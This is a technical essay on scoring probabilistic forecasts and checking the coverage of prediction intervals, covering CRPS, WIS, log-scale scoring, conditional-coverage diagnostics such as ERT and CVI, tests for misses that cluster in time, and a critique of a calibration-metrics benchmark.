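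$$\text{CRPS} = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf{1}[x\ge y]\bigr)^2\,dx.$$

Here $F(x)$ is the probability the forecast assigns to values at or below $x$. The CRPS measures the gap between the forecast and a distribution that puts all its probability on the actual outcome. When the forecast is a single number, both scores equal the absolute error, so an evaluator can compare distributional and single-number forecasts in the same unit.

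The Forecast Hub's 11 levels are unevenly spaced, with extra levels near 100%. For the correct temperature forecaster, the expected WIS with these levels is 0.50 degrees and the expected CRPS is 0.56. The values are not interchangeable, but the two scores usually rank forecasters the same way. Bracher and colleagues found almost perfect agreement between them across 26 influenza models.

Bracher and colleagues also show where the WIS differs from the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome. In their example, 190 patients need hospital beds. One forecast has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The logarithmic score is better for the first forecast, which gave slightly more probability to exactly 190. The WIS is better for the second (88.9 against 105.3 in the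 corrected figures) because its quantiles were closer to 190. They argue that the second forecast would have prepared a planner better.

This tolerance makes the WIS and the CRPS weak checks of calibration. The temperature forecaster who understates the standard deviation as 0.8 has a CRPS only 1% worse than the correct forecaster's, and one who halves the standard deviation has a CRPS 8% worse. Their 90% interval scores are 6% and 52% worse. In the influenza comparison, two models with tails that were much too light scored well on the WIS but exceptionally poorly on the logarithmic score. Anyone who relies on the 90% or 95% intervals should therefore check the scores for those levels separately.

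Cooke (2022), in *Rewarding Honesty vs Rewarding Accuracy*, gives an example of the same weakness. The outcome is again spread evenly between 0 and 1. One expert spreads the forecast evenly between 0 and 0.7, and another between 0.3 and 0.7. The first expert regards 30% of the outcomes as impossible and the second 60%, but both have an expected CRPS of 0.197, compared with 0.167 for the correct forecast. A proper score guarantees only that the correct forecast has the best expected value, not that the better of two wrong forecasts will rank higher.

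*Convolution of Scale Invariant Continuous Ranked Probability Scores* (2023) describes a version of the CRPS that doesn't depend on units and gives an exact test of an expert's statistical accuracy. The paper applies it to 526 experts from 49 studies. It also notes that the CRPS is insensitive to forecasts that are systematically too high or too low, and to underconfident experts.

### Units and the logarithmic scale

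The interval score, the WIS and the CRPS are all in the unit of the outcome, so converting temperatures from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies the scores by 1.8. This is harmless when every forecaster predicts the same quantities, but an average score over quantities of different sizes depends mostly on the largest ones. When scores for forecasts of deaths are averaged nationally, a few populous states in the worst weeks can determine the ranking.

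Bracher and colleagues defend the interval score's dependence on scale for epidemic forecasts. They argue that forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur should be penalised more than forecasting 2 when 4 occur, although the percentage error is the same for both. They also point out that the average percentage error is a poor target for forecasters, because the number that minimises it is neither the median nor the mean of the forecaster's distribution.

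*Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (2023) argues for relative errors in a way that avoids this last problem. The evaluator takes the logarithm of the forecasts and the outcomes, then calculates the usual score. Since the logarithm preserves order, the quantiles of the logarithms are the logarithms of the quantiles, and the score remains proper. However, taking the logarithm of the endpoints of an outcome's shortest interval usually doesn't give the shortest interval for its logarithm.

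Suppose a forecaster issues a 90% interval from 80 to 200 deaths and 400 occur. For a smaller region, the interval is 8 to 20 and 40 occur. The ordinary interval scores are 4,120 and 412. On the logarithmic scale both are

$$\ln\frac{200}{80} + 20\,\ln\frac{400}{200} \approx 14.8.$$

The paper gives three arguments for the log scale. The CRPS of the logarithms works as a relative error for whole distributions. It reflects how well a model predicted the growth rate of an epidemic, which matters because epidemics grow exponentially. If the variance of the outcomes grows with the square of their mean, the expected score doesn't depend on how large the outcomes are.

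The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the paper adds 1 to every count before taking logs. This makes errors on small counts look smaller. Forecasting 200 deaths when 400 occur gives an error of 0.69, and forecasting 2 when 4 occur gives 0.51, although both forecasts are wrong by a factor of two.

*Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections*, a study of COVID-19 projections for England, uses the WIS on the logarithmic scale and interprets it as an approximate percentage error. The approximation holds reasonably well even when the forecast is wrong by a factor of two or three. The study also reports a relative WIS, which compares each model's average score with that of every other model and combines the ratios. The unit cancels out in the ratios, but a model's result depends on which other models are included.

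Changing the scale also changes which errors the score penalizes most. If 100 deaths occur, forecasts of 50 and 150 are equally bad on the ordinary scale. On the logarithmic scale, without the added 1, the errors are 0.69 and 0.41, so the forecast of 50 receives the larger penalty. A hospital deciding how many beds to prepare has reason to prefer the ordinary scale, and a researcher comparing how well models predict growth in regions of different sizes has reason to prefer the logarithmic one.

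## Coverage on average and coverage for each kind of case

Suppose a forecaster's 90% intervals contain every outcome in one half of the cases and 80% of the outcomes in the other half. Coverage over all cases is 90%, so the coverage error is zero. But neither half has 90% coverage, and in the second half the intervals miss twice as often as the forecaster stated.

A forecaster who uses the same interval width every day comes close to this pattern. In the earlier example, errors have a standard deviation of 1 degree on calm days and 2 degrees on unsettled ones, and half of the days are calm. A constant width of 5.23 degrees covers 90% of outcomes overall, but 99.1% on calm days and 80.9% on unsettled days. Someone who needs the forecasts mainly on unsettled days gets intervals that miss about 19% of the time.

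The simplest conformal intervals also have one width for all cases, and their guarantee holds only on average, so coverage can be poor for some kinds of case. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who uses 95% intervals to tell patients how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If 5% of the patients are under 25, the intervals could miss for all of them, contain the outcome for everyone else, and still have 95% average coverage.

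Average coverage also depends on the mix of cases. If the share of unsettled days rose from 50% to 80%, the coverage of the constant-width intervals would fall to 84.5%, although the forecaster had changed nothing. Intervals with 90% coverage on both kinds of day would still have 90% coverage on average. Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, tested ten methods on image datasets, most of which had test cases that differed from the training cases, such as satellite images from other African countries. The methods were well calibrated when there was no such difference, but all of them, including the conformal ones, became highly overconfident on many datasets. Checking coverage for each kind of case beforehand would not have predicted all of these failures, because some test cases were of kinds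 missing from the training data.

### What conditional coverage requires

Conditional coverage rules out this kind of cancellation. Let $x$ stand for the features of a case, which are the facts known at the time of the forecast, such as a patient's age and symptoms. An interval from $l(x)$ to $u(x)$ with nominal level $\lambda$ has conditional coverage if

$$P\bigl(l(x)\le Y\le u(x)\;\big|\;X=x\bigr)=\lambda \quad\text{for every } x.$$

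Average coverage requires the same equation only after averaging over all the values of $x$.

A method that minimizes the size of its intervals can lose conditional coverage. Lei and Wasserman (2012), in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands*, consider a feature and an outcome that are independent, each normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The feature doesn't help predict the outcome, so the correct 90% interval is plus or minus 1.645 in every case. But the smallest region that contains 90% of the points on a plot of outcome against feature is a disc with a radius of 2.15. Intervals read from this disc extend 2.15 to either side when the feature is 0, which gives 97% coverage. When the feature is 2, they extend only 0.78 and coverage is 56%. When the feature is above 2.15 or below -2.15, there is no interval.

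### Why no method can guarantee it

Conformal prediction guarantees average coverage without any assumption about how the outcomes depend on the features. No useful method can do the same for conditional coverage when the features are continuous, because any method that did would produce intervals of infinite average length for almost every value of the features. Barber and colleagues attribute this result to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

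The proof uses the fact that past data can't rule out widely spread outcomes at one particular point. Suppose a method has data on 1,000 past patients and must give a 90% interval for a new one, whose exact combination of age, weight and blood pressure has never occurred before. Now imagine a second population that is identical except among people almost exactly like this patient, whose outcomes spread evenly over a range a million units wide. If only one person in a million belongs to this group, the 1,000 past patients include none of them about 99.9% of the time. The data then look the same in both populations, so the method gives the same interval. To have 90% coverage for this group in the second population, that interval must be about 900,000 units wide on average. The same argument works for a range of any width, so no finite average width is enough.

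The result does not apply to feature values that recur, such as the day of the week, because the past data then contain cases of exactly the same kind. It also does not rule out a useless method that ignores the data and gives the whole number line 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. This method has exactly 90% coverage for every case.

Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee would be easier to achieve, namely 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however anyone defines the group. One simple way is to give everyone 99.5% intervals. If all the misses fell in one group of 10%, that group's miss rate would still be only 5%. With normal errors of constant size, these intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better without further assumptions. For groups as small as 1% of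 the population, the intervals would need 99.95% coverage.

Running the conformal method separately in groups fixed in advance, such as men under 25 and men aged 25 to 35, gives a useful coverage guarantee for each group. Lei and Wasserman explain that this works because each group has a positive probability and so supplies repeated observations. However, each cut-off is then based on less data. With 1,000 past errors in ten equal groups, the true coverage in any one group has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.95 if all the errors set a single cut-off.

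For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues calculate a cut-off in every sufficiently large group that contains the new case, and use the largest cut-off. This always gives the required coverage, but the intervals are reasonably narrow only if the collection of groups is simple compared with the amount of data. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a related compromise. Each case is scored 1 if its interval contains the outcome and 0 if not, and the differences between these scores and the nominal level, weighted by a function of the features, must average zero. If the function equals 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, this condition gives ordinary coverage for that group.

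Another option is to assume that similar cases have similar outcomes, which excludes the tiny group with the wild spread. Under such smoothness conditions, Lei and Wasserman's method approaches conditional coverage as the data grow. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* likewise recommends aiming for approximate conditional coverage. Since the approximation may be poor, an evaluator has to measure it, and this requires the same assumption, because when every case has different features there is only one outcome for each set of features.

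### Coverage by group

The simplest check is to split the test cases into groups and count the hits in each. The coverage gap (CovGap) averages the absolute coverage errors over $G$ groups, where $\text{PICP}_g$ is the measured coverage in group $g$:

$$\text{CovGap}=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G}\left|\,\text{PICP}_g-\lambda\,\right|.$$

With calm and unsettled days as the two groups, the constant-width forecaster has a CovGap of 9.1 points. When groups differ in size, a version that weights them by size is better because it estimates the average gap over cases.

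As with ENCE, chance alone gives a perfect forecaster a CovGap above zero. With $n_g$ cases in each group, its expected value is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{n_g}},$$

which is 3.4 points for 90% intervals and 50 cases per group, and 0.8 points with 1,000 cases per group. Some evaluators report the coverage of the worst group instead of the average gap, which is even more sensitive to chance. With 20 groups of 50 cases, a perfect forecaster's worst group has an average coverage of about 81%. An evaluator can find the level to expect by simulating a perfect forecaster's hits, as for ENCE.

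The choice of groups matters even more. In *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, Sacha Braun and colleagues tested this and several other measures on simulated cases with eight features, only the first of which affected the spread of the outcomes. One set of 90% intervals had a constant width, and its coverage for individual cases differed from 90% by an average of 9.8 points. The other set had 90% coverage for every case. They formed the groups by clustering cases with similar features, as researchers often do. With 1,500 test cases, the CovGap was 1.6 points for the constant-width intervals and 1.4 points for the others.

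The measure failed because most clusters mixed cases with large and small spreads, so the errors cancelled within each cluster as they do in the overall average. Splitting the cases into two groups by the first feature alone would have worked much better, but an evaluator has to know or guess which feature matters.

### Coverage by interval width

One can also group cases by the width of their intervals. Width is a single number, so this requires no choice among features and is easy even when the input is an image. ENCE similarly bins cases by their stated standard deviation.

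To show what such groups can detect, Pernot took 5,000 artificial cases with correct standard deviations and shuffled the standard deviations among the cases. The calibration curve for the whole set stayed fairly close to the diagonal. But when he split the cases into 15 groups by their stated standard deviation, the groups' curves were far apart, because the intervals were too narrow in some groups and too wide in others.

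Grouping intervals by width doesn't help if they all have the same width, because there is only one group and the measure reduces to the absolute coverage error. In the test by Braun and colleagues, this measure was 0.4 points for the constant-width intervals and 1.3 points for the correct ones, so the wrong intervals scored better. Two measures of the statistical dependence between hits and widths also failed, because a constant width is statistically independent of everything.

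Pernot therefore distinguishes consistency (calibration at every level of stated uncertainty) from adaptivity (calibration across the features). An evaluator should check both. He recommends putting error bars on each group's coverage, and testing overall coverage separately because that test uses more cases and so has more power. If the inputs are not numbers, the evaluator can group cases by the forecast value instead. The results can be hard to interpret when very different inputs lead to the same forecast.

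### The worst slab

Worst-slab coverage (WSC) is the lowest coverage found in any slab that contains at least a given share of the cases, for example 10%. A slab is the set of all cases for which a weighted sum of the features lies between two limits, such as all patients for whom age plus half of body weight is between 70 and 80. A computer searches for the worst slab by trying many random sets of weights and many pairs of limits.

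Searching for the worst slab finds some failures that fixed groups would miss, but it is too pessimistic in small samples. The search covers thousands of overlapping slabs, and the forecaster will usually have been unlucky in the one with the lowest coverage. The same effect occurs with the worst of 20 groups, and it grows with the number of features because there are more directions to search. In the eight-feature test, worst-slab coverage was 74% for the constant-width intervals and 79% for the correct ones, so both appeared far below 90%. The problem persisted for the correct intervals even with 50,000 test cases.

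An evaluator can remove this bias by finding the worst slab on half of the test cases and measuring its coverage on the other half. The result estimates the coverage of the selected slab, but another slab may have lower true coverage.

### Predicting the hits

Braun and colleagues' own measure replaces the search for groups with a prediction problem. If intervals have conditional coverage of 90%, every case has a 90% chance of a hit, and nobody who knows the features can predict the hits better than by always saying 90%. If someone can, conditional coverage fails. Their measure, the excess risk of the target coverage (ERT), is the size of that improvement:

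1. Label each test case 1 if its interval contains the outcome and 0 if it doesn't.
2. Split the test cases at random into five parts.
3. Train a classifier on four of the parts to predict the label from the features, and use it to predict the fifth. Repeat this until each part has had its turn.
4. Score these predictions with a proper score, and score the constant prediction of 90% in the same way.
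5. Subtract the average score of the classifier from that of the constant. Lower scores are better, so a positive difference means that the classifier did better.

Classifier tools fit this problem because a hit, unlike a continuous outcome, is a yes-or-no event.

With squared error as the score, the ERT with a perfect classifier is the average squared gap between the true coverage of each case and the nominal level. For the constant-width forecaster, always predicting 90% gives an average squared error of 0.0900, while predicting 99.1% on calm days and 80.9% on unsettled days gives 0.0817. The ERT is the difference, 0.0083, which is the square of the 0.091 gap between the coverage on each kind of day and 90%.

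Braun and colleagues recommend a different score, which gives the average absolute gap directly. If $z_i$ is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, their $L_1$-ERT works out as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i\,(z_i-\lambda),$$

where $s_i$ is +1 if the classifier predicts a coverage above the nominal level, −1 if it predicts a lower one, and 0 if it predicts exactly that level. This is the same sum as in V-ECE, with hits as the outcomes. The difference is that the second model in V-ECE uses only the stated probability, which is the same for every 90% interval, whereas the classifier here uses the features.

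On calm days, $s_i$ should be +1. Each hit adds 0.1 and each miss subtracts 0.9, for an average of 0.991 × 0.1 − 0.009 × 0.9 = 0.091. On unsettled days, $s_i$ should be −1, so each hit subtracts 0.1 and each miss adds 0.9, which also averages 0.091. The $L_1$-ERT is therefore 9.1 points. If the classifier got the sign wrong on unsettled days, the average for those days would be −0.091 and the overall average would be zero.

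A mistake by the classifier can only lower the expected result, so the ERT is a lower bound on the true average gap. A value clearly above zero is evidence that conditional coverage fails. A value near zero is weaker evidence that it holds, because the classifier may have missed the pattern. The bound holds on average, so the estimate from a single sample can exceed the true gap. When overall coverage is near 90%, the $L_1$-ERT has a standard error of about $0.3/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.8 points with 1,500 cases. Trying many classifiers and reporting the largest ERT also breaks the guarantee, because the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high.

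In the test with eight features, the $L_1$-ERT was 9.1 points for the constant-width intervals, close to the true value of 9.8, and −0.5 points for the correct ones. Of all the measures tested, only the two versions of ERT separated the two sets of intervals correctly.

**Over-coverage and under-coverage.** Summing the terms with $s_i=+1$ and dividing by $n$ measures over-coverage, and doing the same for the terms with $s_i=-1$ measures under-coverage. For the constant-width forecaster, both are about 4.6 points. The ERT is their sum, while the ordinary coverage error is their difference, as long as no $s_i$ is zero. Errors that cancel in the ordinary coverage error therefore add up in the ERT.

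The ERT therefore measures more than unevenness. Nominal 90% intervals that contain 85% of outcomes for every kind of case have an ERT of 5 points, all of it under-coverage. An evaluator who wants to measure only unevenness can report the two parts separately, or use the measured coverage as the constant instead of the nominal level.

The ERT is a lower bound, so classifiers that find a higher value are better on average. Braun and colleagues compared several on eight datasets with constant-width conformal intervals. LightGBM, a fast method that combines many decision trees, recovered 69% of the largest $L_1$-ERT that any classifier found. The best, a large pretrained model for tabular data, recovered 73% but took about seven times as long and ran on a graphics processor. Clustering the cases, as CovGap does, recovered only 34%. The figures for the squared-error version were lower, at 46%,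 54% and 10%, because the classifier has to predict the probability of a hit accurately, not just whether it is above or below 90%.

They also used the ERT to compare conformal methods on 12 datasets. The methods designed for conditional coverage had the smallest gaps, but better conditional coverage often came with larger prediction sets. Ranking methods by average width at equal overall coverage can therefore favor those with uneven coverage, as in the example with calm and unsettled days.

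### The conditional validity index

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also train a classifier to predict hits, but they use its predictions differently. If $\hat\eta(x_i)$ is the predicted probability of a hit for case $i$, their conditional validity index (CVI) is

$$\text{CVI}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\,\hat\eta(x_i)-\lambda\,\right|.$$

They adjust the classifier's probabilities with isotonic regression and average the results over five random splits of the data. The index can also be divided into over-coverage and under-coverage.

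Zhou and colleagues also report the share of cases with too little coverage and the average shortfall among them. These numbers are useful because the under-coverage part of the index is the same whether 1% of cases fall short by 50 percentage points or half of the cases fall short by 1 point. A graph of the predicted coverages, sorted from lowest to highest, also shows the difference. A short, deep drop at the left end means that a small group of cases has very poor coverage.

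Unlike the ERT, the CVI is not a lower bound, because after training the formula uses only the classifier's predictions and never compares them with the hits. If the predictions for a perfect forecaster scattered around 90% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the CVI would be about 2.4 points, although the true value is zero. A classifier that is too simple makes the CVI too low. The accuracy of the CVI therefore depends on the classifier, which Zhou and colleagues check with reliability diagrams and the ordinary ECE, both of which suit a yes-or-no event. On nine real datasets, the ECE of the predicted hits was typically below 0.01. However, a low ECE does not rule out a classifier that is too simple, since always predicting the overall coverage would also give a low ECE.

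The index is more convincing as a way to rank methods. Zhou and colleagues ranked nine interval methods by CVI and by exact conditional coverage in four simulated settings. The average correlation between the two rankings was between 0.78 and 0.90, where 1 means the same order. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, did badly when the pattern of hits was complicated. Zhou and colleagues suggest using at least about 800 cases.

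On one of the real datasets, hourly bicycle rentals, constant-width conformal intervals had close to 90% coverage overall. However, the classifier predicted too few hits during the morning and evening commute, and the observed hits broadly confirmed this. Two methods that adapt the width to each case reduced the shortfall. Coverage was most even across the day with the method that predicts the two ends of the interval as quantiles and then applies a conformal correction.

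### Why groups must not depend on the outcome

Even a perfect forecaster appears miscalibrated if an evaluator groups cases by the outcome, as people do when they ask how well forecasts did on the hottest days or in the worst storms.

An example is the ideal forecaster in Gneiting and colleagues' simulation, who knows the state of the atmosphere and issues a correct 90% interval around it. The state and the forecast error each have a standard deviation of 1 degree. The coverage of these intervals is:

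| Degrees above the long-run average | Coverage on days with this outcome | Coverage on days with this forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 90% |
| 1 | 95% | 90% |
| 2 | 82% | 90% |
| 3 | 58% | 90% |

The outcome is the sum of the forecast and the error, so days with extreme outcomes tend to have large errors. On days when the outcome is 3 degrees above average, the forecast is on average 1.5 degrees too low. An evaluator who selects those days is therefore selecting days when the error happened to be large. The forecaster could not have identified them in the morning, and so could not have widened the interval for them in advance. Widening every interval would raise coverage on the hottest days but make the intervals too wide across all the days that looked the same in the morning.

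A fair group is defined by facts known before the outcome, such as a forecast 3 degrees above average. This rules out grouping by anything learned later, like whether a storm changed direction or a share price crashed. An evaluator interested in hot days can group by forecast temperature, season, or the previous day's weather.

Equal opportunity of coverage, a measure from fairness research that groups cases by their outcomes, breaks this rule. In the test with eight features, its value was 0.19 for the correct intervals and 0.34 for the constant-width ones, where zero would be perfect. The correct intervals scored better, but someone who saw only their value would conclude that they were badly wrong.

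### Misses that cluster in time

In a series of forecasts, the evaluator also knows whether the previous interval contained the outcome. Peter Christoffersen based the standard test on this in 1998. If one-step-ahead intervals have the correct coverage given everything known at the time, a miss today does not change the chance of a miss tomorrow.

The test compares the miss rate after a hit with the miss rate after a miss. Suppose a forecaster has this record over 200 pairs of consecutive days:

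| Previous day | Hits | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 168 | 12 | 6.7% |
| Miss | 12 | 8 | 40% |
| All | 180 | 20 | 10% |

Coverage is exactly 90%, so Kupiec's statistic is zero. But on days after a miss, the 90% intervals have only 60% coverage. Christoffersen's statistic compares how probable the record is with two separate miss rates and with a single one:

$$LR_{\text{ind}}=2\ln\frac{(1-\pi_h)^{168}\,\pi_h^{12}\,(1-\pi_m)^{12}\,\pi_m^{8}}{(1-\pi)^{180}\,\pi^{20}}.$$

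Here $\pi_h$ is the miss rate after a hit, $\pi_m$ the miss rate after a miss, and $\pi$ the overall rate. The statistic is 14.9, which exceeds the 5% cut-off of 3.84 (the same as in Kupiec's test), so the evaluator rejects independence. Adding this statistic to Kupiec's gives a joint test of the overall miss rate and independence, with a 5% cut-off of 5.99.

The test is unreliable when misses are rare. If 99% intervals miss three times in a 250-day trading year and two of the misses fall on consecutive days, the statistic is 5.4, so the result depends on a single day. The test also usually fails to detect patterns that don't affect neighbouring days. For example, if the chance of a miss depends only on whether the interval two days earlier missed, the miss rate is the same after a hit as after a miss. Like the binomial tests, it suits only forecasts that don't overlap.

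### Rolling coverage

Longer spells of poor coverage are easier to detect with rolling coverage, which is the share of hits in a window that moves through time. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, calculate it over 100 consecutive forecasts and summarise it as the root mean squared coverage error (RMSCE). If $\text{PICP}_t$ is the coverage in the window that ends at time $t$, and there are $T$ windows,

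$$\text{RMSCE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\bigl(\text{PICP}_t-\lambda\bigr)^2}.$$

They applied it to three large pretrained forecasting models, Chronos, Moirai and TimesFM. For daily bicycle rentals in Washington, Chronos's 80% intervals for one to four days ahead covered 79.6% of outcomes overall. But the RMSCE was 7.9 points, and the models' rolling coverage fell below 60% in some periods. The forecast errors were largest in summer, when demand peaks, and the intervals did not widen enough.

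With 80% intervals, independent hits and a window of 100 forecasts, chance alone gives even a perfect forecaster an RMSCE of about 4 points, so only part of the 7.9 is due to the forecaster. A shorter window would detect shorter spells but is noisier. With 25 forecasts per window, chance alone gives 8 points.

Methods that correct overall coverage can leave this problem in place or make it worse. Adaptive conformal inference widens future intervals a little after each miss and narrows them a little after each hit. On Chronos's forecasts of the Colorado River's flow over the next four days, it achieved 80.4% coverage but raised the RMSCE from 8.9 points, for the model's original intervals, to 19.2. Its small steps adjust the width too slowly when the size of the errors changes suddenly. Cho and Matteson's own method sets the next width from the size of recent errors, and it reduced the RMSCE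 to 6.2 points with similar overall coverage. It had the lowest RMSCE in nearly every comparison at the 80% level, though its advantage shrank for 95% intervals and longer horizons.

Cho and Matteson point out that RMSCE does not measure coverage given everything known at the time of the forecast. Coverage that is too high on some days can still cancel coverage that is too low on others in the same window. If calm and unsettled days alternate, the constant-width forecaster has about 90% coverage in every window of 100 days, so the RMSCE is no higher than chance would produce.

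## What happens when the measures are tested against one another

The constructed examples so far show that two measures can rank the same forecasters differently. Wibbeke and colleagues tested how often this happens with models trained on 16 real and 10 synthetic datasets. They compared 13 measures, including PICP, CWC, the interval score, the CRPS, ENCE and ECPE. After outlier removal, the real datasets had between 164 and 34,941 cases. The synthetic ones had 1,000 cases each and no noise.

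An ensemble of five small neural networks, trained separately for each dataset, gave a normal distribution for each case. Thirty percent of the cases were kept for testing.

### Two groups of measures

Wibbeke and colleagues first checked whether the measures ranked the datasets in the same order, from best forecasts to worst. Most of the measures fell into two groups, which were the same on real and synthetic data. The first contained the interval score, the CRPS, the negative log-likelihood (NLL, the logarithmic score with its sign reversed), the pinball loss (a score for single quantiles), the root mean squared error and the average spread of the forecasts. The second contained Kuleshov's error, ECPE and QCE, which all compare measured shares of outcomes with stated levels. PICP, CWC, ENCE and UCE fitted neither group. On one real dataset, the model was highly reliable according to the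 first group but had the worst result of all according to the second.

Wibbeke and colleagues regard this as inconsistency, because they expect a good model to do well on every measure. Comparing results across datasets can't show that the measures are inconsistent, because a proper score also depends on how predictable the outcome is. For example, a forecaster who correctly states a standard deviation of 2 degrees gets a worse interval score than one who states 0.8 degrees when the true value is 1, but a better ECPE.

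Units may also explain why the measures in the first group agree with one another. The interval score, the CRPS and the root mean squared error are in the unit of the outcome, while the measures in the second group have no unit. Wibbeke and colleagues rescaled the input features to lie between 0 and 1 but do not mention rescaling the outcomes. If the outcomes kept their original units, datasets with large outcome values would score badly on nearly every measure in the first group, even if the forecasts were good.

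Their next comparison avoids both problems because it compares each model with itself, before and after correcting its forecasts. They used four correction methods: Kuleshov's isotonic regression, scaling all standard deviations by a single factor, and two methods that vary the correction from case to case using Gaussian processes. They counted a change in a measure only if it was at least 3% of the original value. For nearly every dataset and method, at least one measure improved while another worsened. The proper scores often barely changed, while the level-based measures changed a lot in both directions.

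A researcher could therefore present almost any correction as a success by choosing which measure to report. This is the benchmark's best-supported finding, because it doesn't depend on knowing which measure is right. Some of the contradictions are probably due to chance, since the ECPE of a well-calibrated model is mostly sampling error and can easily change by 3%. But QUMPHY, a research project on medical signals, compared eight ways of estimating uncertainty and also found that the best method depended on the evaluation measure, among other choices.

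### Deliberate damage

To find out which measures are right, Wibbeke and colleagues needed forecasts whose calibration they knew. They simulated calibrated forecasts for the 16 real datasets and then damaged them in four ways:

1. They multiplied every stated standard deviation by 0.9.
2. They multiplied the standard deviations by factors that rose from 0.9 to 1.1 across the cases.
3. They multiplied every forecast by 0.9.
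4. They multiplied the forecasts by factors from 0.9 to 1.1 and the standard deviations by factors from 1.1 down to 0.9.

A measure counted as detecting the damage if its value worsened by at least 3%. The level-based measures consistently detected the first kind, but the proper scores generally did not. Results for the second kind were mixed, which is unsurprising because in the running example it would only lower the coverage of 90% intervals from 90% to 89.8%. For the third kind, the NLL was the only proper score that reliably worsened, while the others improved.

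Wibbeke and colleagues consider the fourth kind the most realistic, so they repeated the simulation 100 times and counted how often each measure detected it. CWC was the most stable, and ENCE did slightly better than UCE. About half of the level-based measures had shown an improvement. The measures detected it least often in the two smallest datasets, which had 164 and 206 cases. Wibbeke and colleagues advise using at least 500 to 1,000.

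They recommend ENCE as the practical choice, because CWC depends on the penalty setting $\eta$ and on a single nominal level.

### What the 3% rule rewards

The 3% rule compares each change with the measure's starting value, which puts measures with an ideal value near zero at an advantage. These are the expected values in the running example when the forecaster states a standard deviation of 0.9 instead of 1, with 1,000 cases:

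| Measure | Correct forecaster | Standard deviation stated as 0.9 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% interval score | 4.13 | 4.19 | +1.5% |
| CRPS | 0.564 | 0.566 | +0.3% |
| NLL | 1.419 | 1.431 | +0.8% |
| ECPE, nine levels | 0.011 | 0.036 | about +230% |
| ENCE, ten bins | 0.056 | 0.117 | about +110% |
| CWC for 90% intervals, as a multiple of the correct width | 1.7 | 8.2 | about +370% |

Coverage of the 90% intervals falls from 90% to 86.1%, a drop many users would want to know about. All three proper scores worsen, as they should, but none by enough to reach the threshold. At the 95% level, which Wibbeke and colleagues used for PICP, the interval score rises by 2.2%, which is also below the threshold.

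The rise of 0.06 in the interval score is a small percentage change, but with 5,000 cases it is about four standard errors when both forecasts are scored on the same outcomes, so a paired test would detect it nearly every time. A large percentage change can also come from a trivial error. In a dataset as large as the biggest one in the benchmark, understating the standard deviation by only 1% would raise ENCE by about a third.

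A percentage change in the NLL depends on the unit of measurement. If the temperatures are in units of four degrees, the errors have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the correct forecaster's NLL is 0.033. The same understatement still adds 0.012, but that is now a rise of 37%, so whether the NLL passes the 3% rule also depends on the unit.

### Forecasts scattered around the outcomes

The simulated forecasts have a more serious problem. Wibbeke and colleagues took the real outcome $y$, chose a standard deviation $\sigma$, and drew the forecast from a normal distribution centred on $y$, whereas in real forecasting the forecast comes first and the outcome scatters around it. The simulated errors have the stated size, so average coverage is correct. But the highest forecasts tend to be too high, because they are mostly ones that happened to land above their outcomes. Moving them toward the middle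 can improve them.

This matters for the third kind of damage. If the original error is $e$, the forecast is $y+e$, and after multiplication by 0.9 the new error is $0.9e-0.1y$. Its mean square is

$$0.81\,\sigma^2 + 0.01\,\overline{y^2},$$

where $\overline{y^2}$ is the mean squared outcome. This is less than the original $\sigma^2$ whenever $\overline{y^2}$ is less than $19\,\sigma^2$. For such datasets, the "damage" makes the forecasts more accurate. With a real calibrated forecaster, whose errors are unrelated to the forecasts, the same multiplication could only increase the squared error.

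Suppose the outcomes are small compared with the errors. Multiplying the forecasts by 0.9 then reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 1 to 0.9, while the stated standard deviation stays at 1. Coverage of the 90% intervals rises to 93.2% and ENCE rises to 0.10, because the intervals are now slightly too wide. The interval score improves by 8.6%, because the forecasts are closer to the outcomes. Wibbeke and colleagues would count the interval score as mistaken, but it and ENCE are both right, since the forecasts became more accurate and less well calibrated.

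How often this happened depends on the scale of the outcomes. The simulated standard deviation was

$$\sigma = \max\left(0.05R + \sin^2\frac{2\pi y}{R} + z,\; \epsilon\right),$$

where $R$ is the range of the outcomes, $z$ is a random number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of $0.05R$, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps $\sigma$ positive. The sine term is always between 0 and 1, whatever the unit. If the outcomes were rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and spread evenly, this term would make the average variance about 0.43. The typical error would then be larger than the spread of the outcomes themselves, and multiplying the forecasts by 0.9 would reduce the mean squared error by 18%.

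If the outcomes kept units in which $R$ is large, the sine term would hardly matter and the average variance would be about $0.0048R^2$. Multiplying by 0.9 would then reduce the squared error only if the root mean square of the outcomes was below about 30% of their range, which is plausible for skewed quantities with many values near zero. For outcomes spread evenly from zero upward, it would increase the squared error by about 50%.

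The formula also favours the measures that did best. When $R$ is large, the random term pushes the sum below zero in about 16% of cases, and the stated standard deviation becomes $\epsilon$, which is close to zero. The forecasts in these cases almost equal their outcomes, so multiplying them by 0.9 makes them wrong by about 10% of the outcome, and their intervals miss almost every time. Coverage of 95% intervals drops to around 80%, which multiplies CWC by several hundred. The first of ENCE's ten bins contains only these cases, and dividing by their near-zero standard deviation gives a very large value. The NLL also becomes very large because it divides by the variance.

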